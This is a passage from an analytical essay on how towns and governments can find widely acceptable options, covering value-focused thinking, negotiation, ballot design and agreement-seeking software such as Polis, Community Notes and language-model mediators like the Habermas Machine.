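In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Daniel Schmachtenberger says that a typical proposition "gets half the votes almost all the time" because it benefits some things and harms others. He calls voting "some kind of sublimated war". In Civilization Emerging's *Ep80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*, he gives the example of a carbon tax that the United States and Europe adopt but China does not. The tax would affect the balance of power as well as the climate, and people who care about what it harms will "actively resist it".

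Votes are less evenly split than he suggests. All 53 of Austin's bond questions in the 1980s passed, many of them easily. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found in 2020 that most new laws in the US Congress still win substantial support from both parties.

When a vote is close, the drafter may have intended it. Suppose the school budget will be 40 if the superintendent's proposal fails, and the median voter wants to spend 100. A proposal of 100 would win the votes of everyone whose ideal budget is above 70. The superintendent instead proposes 160, which wins only those whose ideal is 100 or more, because she wants the money and needs only a majority. Telling her what everybody cares about would not change her proposal.

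People also oppose proposals that do them no harm. In experiments the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students backed a generous or a harsh welfare programme depending largely on which party they believed had endorsed it. Schmachtenberger similarly says that even a fairly good solution will meet resistance from people who don't understand the issue. The storage pond would help all three groups in the dam town, but it loses to the dam as long as the groups' forecasts conflict.

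#### Whether a widely acceptable option exists

The fourth step is pointless unless there is a better proposal to find. In *What are the policies that everyone wants to vote for*, Travis M. reports dozens of policies that appealed to people on the left, in the centre and on the right. But people can agree on dozens of policies and still find no abortion law that they all accept.

In a simple model, each new proposal has an even chance of being acceptable to each group, independently of the others.

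| Number of groups | Chance that one proposal suits all of them | Chance that at least one of 100 proposals does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

Searching therefore works well when there are a few separate concerns and poorly when there are many. The independence assumption matters even more. If whatever pleases one group displeases another, as when three people divide $90, no search will find a division that gives all three more than the last one did.

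Schmachtenberger complains that people assume there is a trade-off before they have looked for a way round it, though he doesn't claim that a solution without trade-offs always exists. He thinks town halls once helped people find such solutions, because residents could reshape a proposal as they talked, and that the internet could do this again. But when the political scientist Frank Bryan studied more than 1,400 Vermont town meetings held between 1970 and 1998, he found that on average only about a fifth of registered voters attended, so the concerns raised were not everybody's. Experiments give good support to Schmachtenberger's complaint that people stop looking too soon.

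### Objectives before options

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney thinks people should list their objectives first, but usually start by comparing whichever options are in front of them. In his approach, which he calls value-focused thinking, people ask why each objective matters, to separate ends from means. They then use the objectives one at a time as prompts for new options.

A farmer in the dam town might first say that he wants a dam. When asked why, he says he wants water in August, and when asked why again, he says he wants his crops to survive. Mending the mains could also provide water in August, and he could plant hardier crops that are more likely to survive. People are unlikely to think of hardier crops while they are discussing the height of a dam.

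*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. When the full set of options wasn't obvious, people came up with fewer than half of those they might have wanted, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. If quality varies as in the earlier calculation about menus, the best option has an average quality of 0.667 for somebody who thinks of two options out of five, compared with 0.833 for somebody who thinks of all five. The gain is smaller if people tend to think of their best options first. Prompting people with their own objectives helped them think of more and better options. Siebert (2016) found that the prompts improved the options of both experienced and inexperienced people.

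People are also bad at listing their objectives, which is a problem for a method that starts with objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 and matched them to what they had written. On average, the 62 who completed the task correctly had thought of 6.0 of the relevant objectives and missed 7.6. Of these, 71% missed at least one of their own five most important objectives, and 10% missed the most important one.

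Having time to think did not solve this problem. In another of the studies, 28 students choosing summer internships had a week to list their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 relevant objectives and found 6.8. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had found.

To check that the students were paying attention, Bond and colleagues had them rate an extra objective that none of them had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't simply giving everything a high rating. Later experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found two easy remedies. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, if they saw the names of broad categories, or if someone challenged them to do better and warned them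 that they had left out something important. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

All these people were deciding for themselves, but a town has to combine the objectives of people who want different things. The evidence on how to do this consists mostly of cases reported by the people who ran them. *Creating Policy Alternatives Using Stakeholder Values* describes a workshop in Sabah, Malaysia, that based negotiations on the participants' objectives. *Value-Focused Thinking in a Difficult Context* describes tourism planning in Guimaras, in the Philippines, where planners had already committed to a scheme that faced severe obstacles. After interviews and a workshop in which the parties weighted their objectives, the planners pursued two new approaches. This shows that the method can get people past a stuck proposal, but there was no comparison case to show what ordinary talks would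 have achieved.

Keeney and his colleagues also tried a "public value forum", in which members of the public build formal models of their own values. According to *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, the models often conflicted with participants' first judgments, and when participants resolved the conflicts, they moved towards more moderate options. The procedure was too slow and expensive for large representative samples.

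### Looking behind positions

Roger Fisher and William Ury gave similar advice to negotiators in *Getting to Yes* (1981). They distinguished what someone demands (a position) from the reason for demanding it (an interest). In their best-known example, two people in a library quarrel over whether to open a window. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so the librarian opens a window in the next room.

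Their larger example is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping some, so no line on the map satisfied both. Egypt's main interest was sovereignty, and Israel's was to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. At Camp David in 1978, the two countries agreed that Egypt would get the whole peninsula back but keep its forces out of much of it.

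Negotiators often miss such agreements, even easy ones. In 1996 Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec combined the results of 32 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. On some issues both sides wanted the same thing, but people failed to notice this about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases they settled on something that both sides liked less.

Fisher and Ury also tell negotiators to work out their best alternative to an agreement, which is each side's own fallback. If hotel owners can get a full lake by suing the town, they will reject any proposal worth less to them than the lawsuit. Interest-based bargaining can find an option that everyone prefers to their own fallback, but it can't create one when the interests themselves are opposed.

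### Trading across issues

People with opposed interests have more room to agree when there are several issues. Suppose the farmers and hotel owners disagree about who may use the river water and who may use the land beside it. Each side wants both, but the farmers value the water at 7 and the land at 3, while the hotel owners value the water at 3 and the land at 7.

| Settlement | Farmers | Hotel owners | Total |
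|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues equally | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | 10 |
| Farmers take the water, hotel owners the land | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the two sides still want opposite outcomes on each issue. Each side gains 2 only because they differ in how much they care about the issues. If both sides valued each issue at 5, trading would gain them nothing.

To find the trade, people must reveal what matters to them, and they have a reason to lie. Suppose the two sides aim for equal gains and the hotel owners pretend to value each issue at 5. The farmers then have to hand over a sixth of the water to make the gains look equal. Measured by their true values, the hotel owners end up with 7.5 and the farmers with about 5.8. If the farmers tell the same lie, the trade appears to have no advantage, and the two sides may split everything and get 5 each.

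A trade can also raise costs for people outside it. If it adds 5 to the ratepayers' bill compared with splitting, the town loses more than the 4 that the traders gain. In 1973 William Riker and Steven Brams showed that a series of such trades can leave every legislator worse off, even though each trade benefits the two who make it, because each legislator also bears losses from the trades others make.

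Ballots also make trades difficult. A trade has to pass or fail as a package, because if the town votes on water and land separately, either side can vote for its half and against the rest. Many American states limit each ballot initiative to a single subject, which rules out some useful packages. The limit is meant to stop packages from including something voters would never approve by itself.

### Deals that depend on who is right

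Differences in forecasts, like differences in values, can help two sides reach a deal. In a standard 1986 book on negotiation, David Lax and James Sebenius recommend contingent agreements, whose terms depend on what happens. For example, two sides that disagree about what the weather will be can agree on who pays whom in each kind of weather.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the argument about spurious agreement. Suppose a project would cost the farmers and the hotel owners 0.5 each, whatever the weather. Someone adds a clause under which the hotel owners pay the farmers 1 if the coming decades are dry, and the farmers pay the hotel owners 1 if they are wet. Each group is 90% sure it will receive the payment, so each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the clause and 0.3 from the whole deal. Both groups therefore sign, even though together they are certain to lose 1.

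Other contingent deals pass the same test. Suppose mending the mains is worth 13 to the town if the repair holds and 5 if it doesn't. The work costs a contractor 8, and he charges 10. He is 95% sure that the repair will hold, but the council thinks the chance is 60%, so it expects a value of 9.8 and refuses. He then offers to refund 4 if the repair fails. Counting the possible refund, the council now expects to get 11.4 for the 10 it pays, so it accepts. The contractor expects a profit of 1.8.

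The refund clause works because the two sides disagree, but the deal doesn't depend on either of them being wrong. Both would gain if they shared any estimate above 50%, including the contractor's 95% or the council's 60%, so the deal passes the no-betting test that the duel failed. The clause also gives the contractor a reason to do the job well. If he had refused to offer a refund, the council would have learned something about how confident he was.

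Such deals are hard for a town to make with its own residents. Someone must be able to collect from the losing side decades later, when many voters will have moved or died, and both sides must agree now on who will measure the rain.

### Options that work under every forecast

The town could instead look for options that do well whichever forecast is right. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, have developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts test each option against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, including those each party believes in, so nobody has to give up their forecast to take part. The analysts look for the conditions under which each option fails, then redesign it to fail less often.

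A safe option may still be mediocre. Suppose a deep well would be worth 2 to every group in dry decades and −1 in wet ones, while the pond is worth 0.3 in both. The well is better if the chance of dry decades is above about 43%. If the farmers are right that the chance is 90%, the well is worth 1.7 to each group on average, and the town gives up 1.4 per group by choosing the pond because the hotel owners disagree.

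A plan that changes with the evidence can recover some of this loss. The town could build the pond now and drill the well only if the next five years are dry. Like the bet, this plan depends on the weather, but it improves the decision instead of only moving money from one group to the other. London's plan for flooding on the Thames, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, is similar. Officials monitor sea level and other signs, and bring expensive works forward or delay them accordingly. Such plans suit choices that can wait, but they don't help when people disagree about what the well is for.

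### Drafting in public

These methods were designed for small groups in a room. Several governments have tried to let a wider public write the options.

British Columbia's citizens' assembly of 2004 came close to Keeney's method. Its 160 members, mostly drawn by lot, first settled on what they wanted from an electoral system: fair results, local representation and more choice for voters. They then worked out two complete systems, compared them, and recommended one by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, the plan narrowly missed the 60% it needed to pass, and in a second vote in 2009, only 39% supported a version of it. Strong agreement among people who have spent a year drafting a plan together is therefore weak evidence that the public will agree.

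After its banks collapsed in 2008, Iceland invited the public to help draft a new constitution. In 2010 about 950 people, mostly chosen at random, spent a day discussing the values it should express. Voters then elected 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural flaws, but parliament appointed nearly all the winners to a constitutional council. The council posted successive drafts online in 2011 and received about 3,600 comments and several hundred formal suggestions. The political scientist Alexander Hudson traced the suggestions and found that about one in ten changed the text.

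All 25 members approved the final draft. In an advisory referendum in Iceland in October 2012, with a turnout of 49%, about two thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. On a separate question, 83% said that natural resources not already in private hands should belong to the nation. Parliament never adopted the draft. Constitutional amendments in Iceland must pass two parliaments with an election in between, and the bill failed to pass before the 2013 election.

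Iceland's council produced a popular text, so the public can evidently help draft one. But the established parties, whose votes were needed to pass the draft, had little part in writing it. By Schmachtenberger's own reasoning, the drafters had left out the concerns of people who could block it.

### More than two options on the ballot

When drafters can't agree on one proposal, they can put several to the voters. New Zealand has done this well and badly.

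In 1992, New Zealand asked voters whether to change the voting system and which of four alternatives they preferred. About 85% wanted a change, and 70% chose the same alternative. A year later, that alternative beat the existing system in a binding vote, 54% to 46%. The second vote let people compare a specific proposal with the status quo, which British voters could not do in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

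New Zealand's flag referendums asked voters to choose an alternative design before asking whether they wanted a new flag. The public sent in 10,292 designs, and a panel appointed by the government cut them to 40 and then to four. Two of the four were the same design by Kyle Lockwood in different colours. Parliament added a fifth, Red Peak, after a public petition. Voters ranked the five in late 2015.

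| Stage | Leading option | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| First choices, 2015 | Lockwood, red and blue: 41.6% | Lockwood, black and blue: 40.2% |
| After transfers, 2015 | Lockwood, black and blue: 50.6% | Lockwood, red and blue: 49.4% |
| Final vote, March 2016 | Existing flag: 56.7% | Lockwood, black and blue: 43.3% |

The exercise began with more than 10,000 ideas, but narrowed to a choice between two nearly identical designs and then to a yes-or-no vote. The result doesn't prove that the panel chose badly, because many people liked the old flag and others voted against the prime minister, John Key, who had campaigned for a new one.

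When Swiss citizens propose a constitutional change, parliament may put a counter-proposal beside it on the ballot. Voters can say yes to both, and a third question asks which they prefer if both pass. Together, the three questions compare each pair of options among the initiative, the counter-proposal and the status quo, as Condorcet's method requires. The prospect of a counter-proposal also encourages bargaining, and sponsors often withdraw an initiative once parliament has offered enough of what they wanted.

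#### The preferendum

The Belgian writer David Van Reybrouck wants much longer ballots, particularly for climate policy. Under his plan, which Gardels describes in *The Climate Of Democracy*, a citizens' assembly would draw up a list of proposals and the whole electorate would rate each one on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Voters would also mark the ones they care about most. The government would then act on the results. Van Reybrouck calls this "nuanced input to responsible public authorities".

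The marks are the most promising part because they record what an ordinary ballot leaves out. If farmers mark the water and hotel owners mark the land, anyone can see that the two groups could make a trade.

Rating proposals one at a time creates a different problem. Suppose 60% of voters agree with building a hospital, 60% with building a school and 60% with keeping taxes as they are, but the town can have only two of the three. All three proposals have majority support, even if no voter agreed with more than two. The government has to drop one, and it can claim popular support for whichever two it keeps. Gardels argues for the preferendum but has no trial of it to report.

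Long ballots also tire people. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson studied elections in San Diego County, where the same contest appears higher or lower on the ballot in different places. The further down a proposition came, the more voters skipped it or voted no. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that about 6% of the propositions in their data failed but would have passed if listed at the top of the ballot.

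Asking people to rank the options forces them to face trade-offs, but it makes majority cycles possible. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate would lack a Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. Cycles are rarer in real electorates, but they still become more likely as options are added.

Someone therefore has to keep the list short, and whoever does so is again an agenda setter. The members of an assembly drawn by lot have less at stake than a school superintendent, but they still decide which proposals to merge, how to word them and which to leave out. Software can now sort and redraft thousands of suggestions, but whoever configures it then makes some of those decisions. If residents can add an option by petition, as New Zealanders did with Red Peak, an editor has less power to keep options off the ballot, but the ballot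 gets longer.

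## Software that looks for agreement across divided groups

Several computer systems look for statements that win support from people who usually disagree. If thousands of suggestions were cut to a short list by popularity alone, the largest group's favourites would fill it. Polis and Community Notes select from statements people have written. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write statements as well as select them.

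### Statements that every group supports

Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. Participants see one short statement at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. The software then does three things:

1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
2. It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together.
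3. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups and looks for statements that all the groups support.

Polis ranks statements by shared support, which it calculates by multiplying the shares of each group that agree, with a small correction for low numbers. Suppose one group contains 80% of the dam town's participants and another the remaining 20%.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall agreement | Product |
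|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Mend the water mains | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The dam is more popular overall, but the mains come out well ahead on the product because neither group dislikes them.

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese volunteers and officials set up together. In 2015 they used Polis to discuss Uber, many of whose drivers had no professional licence. Participants first split into pro-Uber and pro-taxi groups, then wrote new statements that might appeal to both. About 95% eventually agreed that the government should push taxi firms to match Uber's quality of service. The organisers took the statements with broad support to a broadcast meeting with Uber, taxi associations and ministries, and in 2016 the government allowed app-based taxis with licensed drivers. Uber suspended its service in February 2017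 after Taiwan raised its fines, and returned that April in partnership with licensed car-rental firms.

A larger consultation took place in early 2025, when Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what the area should be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, or 3% of the total. About 2,370 ideas won support from at least 80% of the people who voted on them. That is a striking amount of agreement in a divided country, but voters didn't have to choose between the ideas, and no council could carry out all 2,370.

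### Whether an agreed statement is a workable policy

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes in 119 Polis conversations drew more agreement than disagreement. A search for shared support also favours vague statements. If 95% of both groups in the dam town agree that "the town should have reliable water at a reasonable cost", its score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, far above the score for mending the mains. It scores higher because it doesn't mention who pays or what gets built.

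The statement about taxis has some of the same weakness. It gave officials a direction, but they still had to decide who needed which licence, and Uber fought their decision. Such an agreement can be worth having, like the vague laws Sunstein defends, but it isn't consent to any particular measure. An organiser can test an agreed statement by adding a price and asking again, for instance whether people would still want the mains mended if it raised water bills by 5%.

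The statements on which groups disagree may be more useful than those on which they agree, because they can show what people need to discuss. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on regulating artificial intelligence. Polis sorted the participants into five groups, and the organisers then held in-person discussions about the most divisive statements.

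#### Who shapes a Polis conversation

The organisers control much of what participants see. In Gelauff's data, they wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation and rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. The data show little sign that they mainly removed unpopular opinions. Participants passed more often on rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes than on comparable statements, but didn't disagree with them significantly more. This evidence doesn't cover statements that organisers rejected before anyone could vote on them.

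The program's design matters too. Polis normally shows popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as an otherwise similar one that everybody opposed. (A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

Polis can't report fewer than two groups, and it reported exactly two in about three quarters of the conversations. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is more correct, so a headline saying the public has split into two camps may partly reflect how the software forms groups.

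### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to facts. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The platform at first published notes by simple majority. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), it switched on 28 February 2022 to a model that predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

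predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is how favourable ratings are in general.
- i_u is how generous this user is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the model has allowed for everything else.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant, both as positions on one line. Their product is positive if user and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

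The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It does this without any labels for who is on which side. A note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear in public.

Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, and users have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1.

| | i_n | f_n | Rating from the + side | Rating from the − side | Average if 80% of raters are on the + side |
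|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Note B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Note B has the higher average, but only Note A qualifies. The model puts much of B's popularity down to its slant.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps the model to a single line of viewpoints "to avoid overfitting". The designers worry that a more complicated model would pick up chance patterns in the data. But if the line mostly separated left from right, a note could pass with approval from left-wing and right-wing farmers while every hotel owner rejected it.

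#### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The published notes seem to be good. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But X publishes only 9% of the notes people write, and those appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see it already have. Meta, which adopted X's approach in 2025, reports publishing 6%.

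Part of the delay comes from the penalty on large values, which works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. If raters score a note 0.5 higher on average than their habits and viewpoints would predict, the note needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold. If they score it 0.6 higher, it needs 18. Many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every condition except the minimum i_n, and calculated that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, but this doesn't speed up the rating.

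Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has more support and less opposition, on both sides, than several notes that X has already published. In a replay on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 35,945 additional notes, which outside raters found about as helpful as the notes that only X's own system published. Notes that both systems published came out a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the new rule, a modest gain against a 26-hour delay.

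#### Whether agreement tracks truth

Opponents are less likely than allies to share the same mistake, so agreement between them is better evidence. Suppose half of all notes are true. The side a note favors approves 80% of true notes and 50% of false ones, while the other side approves 30% and 5%. If a note needed only the favored side's approval to be published, 62% of published notes would be true. Requiring approval from both sides, judging independently, would raise that to 91%.

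However, both sides approve only 24% of the true notes, so the other 76% stay hidden. The method therefore combines high accuracy with low coverage. The 98% figure covers a single subject and does not account for the accurate notes that never appeared. *Community Notes* (2025) adds that the method does not correct bias by omission.

The test also fails if both sides believe the same falsehood, as when all the villagers thought their well was clean. In the dam town, farmers would mark down any note that favoured the wet forecast and hotel owners any note that favoured the dry one, so no note would appear about rainfall, the dispute that matters most to the vote. Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

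### Letting a model write the statement

Polis and Community Notes can only pick from what people have submitted. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model draft new statements instead. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works as follows:

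1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a batch of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how they would rank the drafts. A ranked voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the winner of this simulated election. The system repeats the process to produce four finalists.
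4. The participants rank the finalists themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the more popular statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the analysis controlled for length.

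In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. To test whether people liked a revision just because they had put work into it, the researchers also compared revisions that used the criticisms with new drafts that ignored them, and the revisions did better. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when members only read one another's opinions.

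The models were versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 and is far weaker than current systems. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how today's models would compare with a human mediator.

#### What the machine leaves out

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original design set aside whether participants' opinions were well informed. In the dam town, the farmers and hotel owners would both write that they wanted the dam. A draft saying that the dam would "secure the town's future" would please both groups, but their agreement would be spurious because their forecasts conflict, and nothing in the procedure would show them this.

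Software that looks for agreement could also expose factual disagreements among people who support the same proposal. Participants' written paragraphs, unlike their ballots, may reveal that one supporter expects drought and another expects rain. If designers instruct the model to look for contradictions, it could report that the two groups cannot both be right.

The 2026 paper also discusses larger groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The software would find a common statement at each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results from the clusters. Residents could check each stage. But Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from large groups may produce "short, bland statements". Merging in stages could also lose the views of small minorities. A view held by 10% of residents would have one supporter at a typical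 table, and might disappear in the first round even though 100 people shared it.

Even if software reads quickly, people still need time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but residents who don't take part themselves learn nothing from the discussion and may be as surprised by the result as any other outsider.

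### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees deeply may have no common statement worth writing. Generative social choice, the method in the 2023 paper by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, asks a model for several statements that represent the population in proportion to its size. To represent 100 people with five statements, each standing for 20 people, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model for the statement that 20 people would support as strongly as possible, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20.
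2. Assign that statement to the 20 people who support it most, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with everyone who is left until there are five statements.

The method guarantees that no large enough group has been overlooked. There can't be 20 people who all score their assigned statements below, say, 4 but would all give some other statement a 4 or more, even one nobody thought of. If such a statement existed, the model should have produced it while those people were still waiting to be assigned one.

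The proof requires the model to find the best possible statement and to predict correctly how people would rate it, but real models do both imperfectly. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) note in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants liked statements from a simple request to a language model about as much as those from the full method. The full method's advantage is therefore more in protecting groups that a simple request might overlook than in raising average satisfaction.

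The five statements don't settle anything, since they may contradict one another. But they could supply options for a ballot, because each would have a known amount of support. A town that used the method with three statements might get one for the farmers, one for the hotel owners and one for the ratepayers. A single statement in favour of the dam would have left out the ratepayers' objections.

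### A veto in proportion to size

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, return to the search for one statement and ask what "common ground" should mean. They object that the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, favours majorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, and that revised statements gave them more than their proportional weight, but these results are averages and don't guarantee that a minority is protected in any particular group.

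Under the 2026 paper's definition, a statement is common ground if no group of voters can block it. A group can block a statement if its share of the voters, plus the share of all possible statements that every member prefers to that one, is more than 100%. Larger groups can therefore block a statement more easily. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example of the insult, any minority larger than 1% could block it, because its members all prefer the other 99% of statements.

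Since language models can write endlessly many statements, nobody can check them all. Chooi and colleagues use sampling:

1. Ask the model for a random batch of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and have them strike out the remaining statement they like least.
3. Repeat until one statement is left.

A short argument shows why this works within the batch. Suppose there are 101 statements and 100 strikes, and the people who made 30 of the strikes all prefer the same 75 statements to the winner. The winner was still available each time they struck a statement, so they must have removed 30 statements they liked even less. Those 30, the 75 they prefer and the winner add up to 106 statements, but there are only 101, so no such group can exist.

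The paper then proves that a large enough batch gives nearly the same protection against all possible statements. The size needed depends heavily on the precision wanted, but not on the number of voters. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of keeping the combined shares of any objecting group within 110% requires about 10,800 statements and as many strikes. Nobody will read thousands of statements to find the worst, so a model would have to predict people's choices, and the guarantee would then depend on its predictions.

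#### Results with simulated voters

Much smaller samples did well in the paper's experiments, which used no human participants. An OpenAI model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The selection methods saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The score measures by how much the two shares exceed 100% for the group with the strongest objection, so 0.10 means a total of 110%, and lower is better. These are the average scores on abortion:

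| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by vetoes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model writes a statement, knowing only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model also sees the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model sees descriptions of the 20 voters instead | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| A statement at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

With mixed voters, the Schulze method scored 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings scored 0.087, which is worse than choosing at random. The veto method did well partly because it is designed to achieve what the score measures.

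In the right-hand column, a model that seemed good at finding common ground in a mixed population did worse than chance with conservatives unless it was told who they were. It had apparently written what would suit the general public. The same could happen in any town whose residents differ from the people in a model's training data, though the "conservatives" here were also simulated by a model.

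### Who writes the prompt

The veto depends on the pool of possible statements, so whoever instructs the model can change people's power without changing any votes. Suppose the ratepayers, a third of the town, prefer every statement without a dam to every statement with one. If 30% of the pool includes the dam, they can block all of those statements. If the mayor rewrites the prompt so that half the pool includes it, they can block only the versions they like least. This makes her an agenda setter, and residents may not notice because each still has the same number of strikes.

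Chooi and colleagues say the pool must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One option, which they use in their experiments, is to pick voters at random and generate a statement from each one's point of view. This makes the pool reflect the voters' views, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. While their forecasts conflict, the farmers and hotel owners would supply two thirds of the statements, all in favour of the dam. They could block every statement against it, and the town would end up with the version of the dam that ratepayers mind least.

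The models can also interpret some people's writing less accurately than others'. Tessler and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, in which case it would misrepresent them. Showing participants the model's predictions and letting them correct mistakes would help. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, proposes checking whether a summary gives some ideas or groups more space than others, and whether translation and rewriting alter some people's views more than others'. Such checks won't bring in people who stay away, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups are markedly less willing to accept AI mediation.

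### Informing a decision or making it

If a program could represent everyone's views better than a yes-or-no ballot, a town might be tempted to skip the vote. Revel and Pénigaud argue against this in their paper, which also circulates as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. They want people to treat the output as a compass that suggests directions, and never as a binding decision. Their case has several parts:

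- As Riker also argued, there is no collective will waiting for anyone to measure it.
- People can consent to a procedure only if they understand it. Everyone can see how one person, one vote works, but few can see how a language model weighed their paragraph against a neighbour's.
- Voters can question officials and remove them. A model can produce a plausible justification for any output, but it can't take responsibility for one.
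- People who believe that a system knows better than they do may stop challenging it.

Riker made the first point about elections, so it isn't a reason to let a vote bind people but not a summary. The points about understanding and responsibility are stronger, though they count against some systems more than others. Anyone can follow the striking-out procedure with real voters, but Gelauff couldn't reproduce Polis's groups from the published data, even though Polis uses no language model to form them.

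Revel and Pénigaud see more promise in helping people reflect. They imagine software that would question each participant, offer contrary facts and other people's experiences, and report irreconcilable differences as well as agreement. Nobody has shown that it would work at scale, and a program that offers facts can also mislead or steer people. Reber is more sceptical of the existing platforms, which he says offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the philosopher Volpe, who objects that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

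In practice, a program that advises can also come close to deciding. If a council puts the program's draft on the ballot as the only alternative to the fallback, residents still have the final vote, but the program has in effect set the agenda. Publishing the program's instructions and rejected drafts would at least let residents see what was left out.
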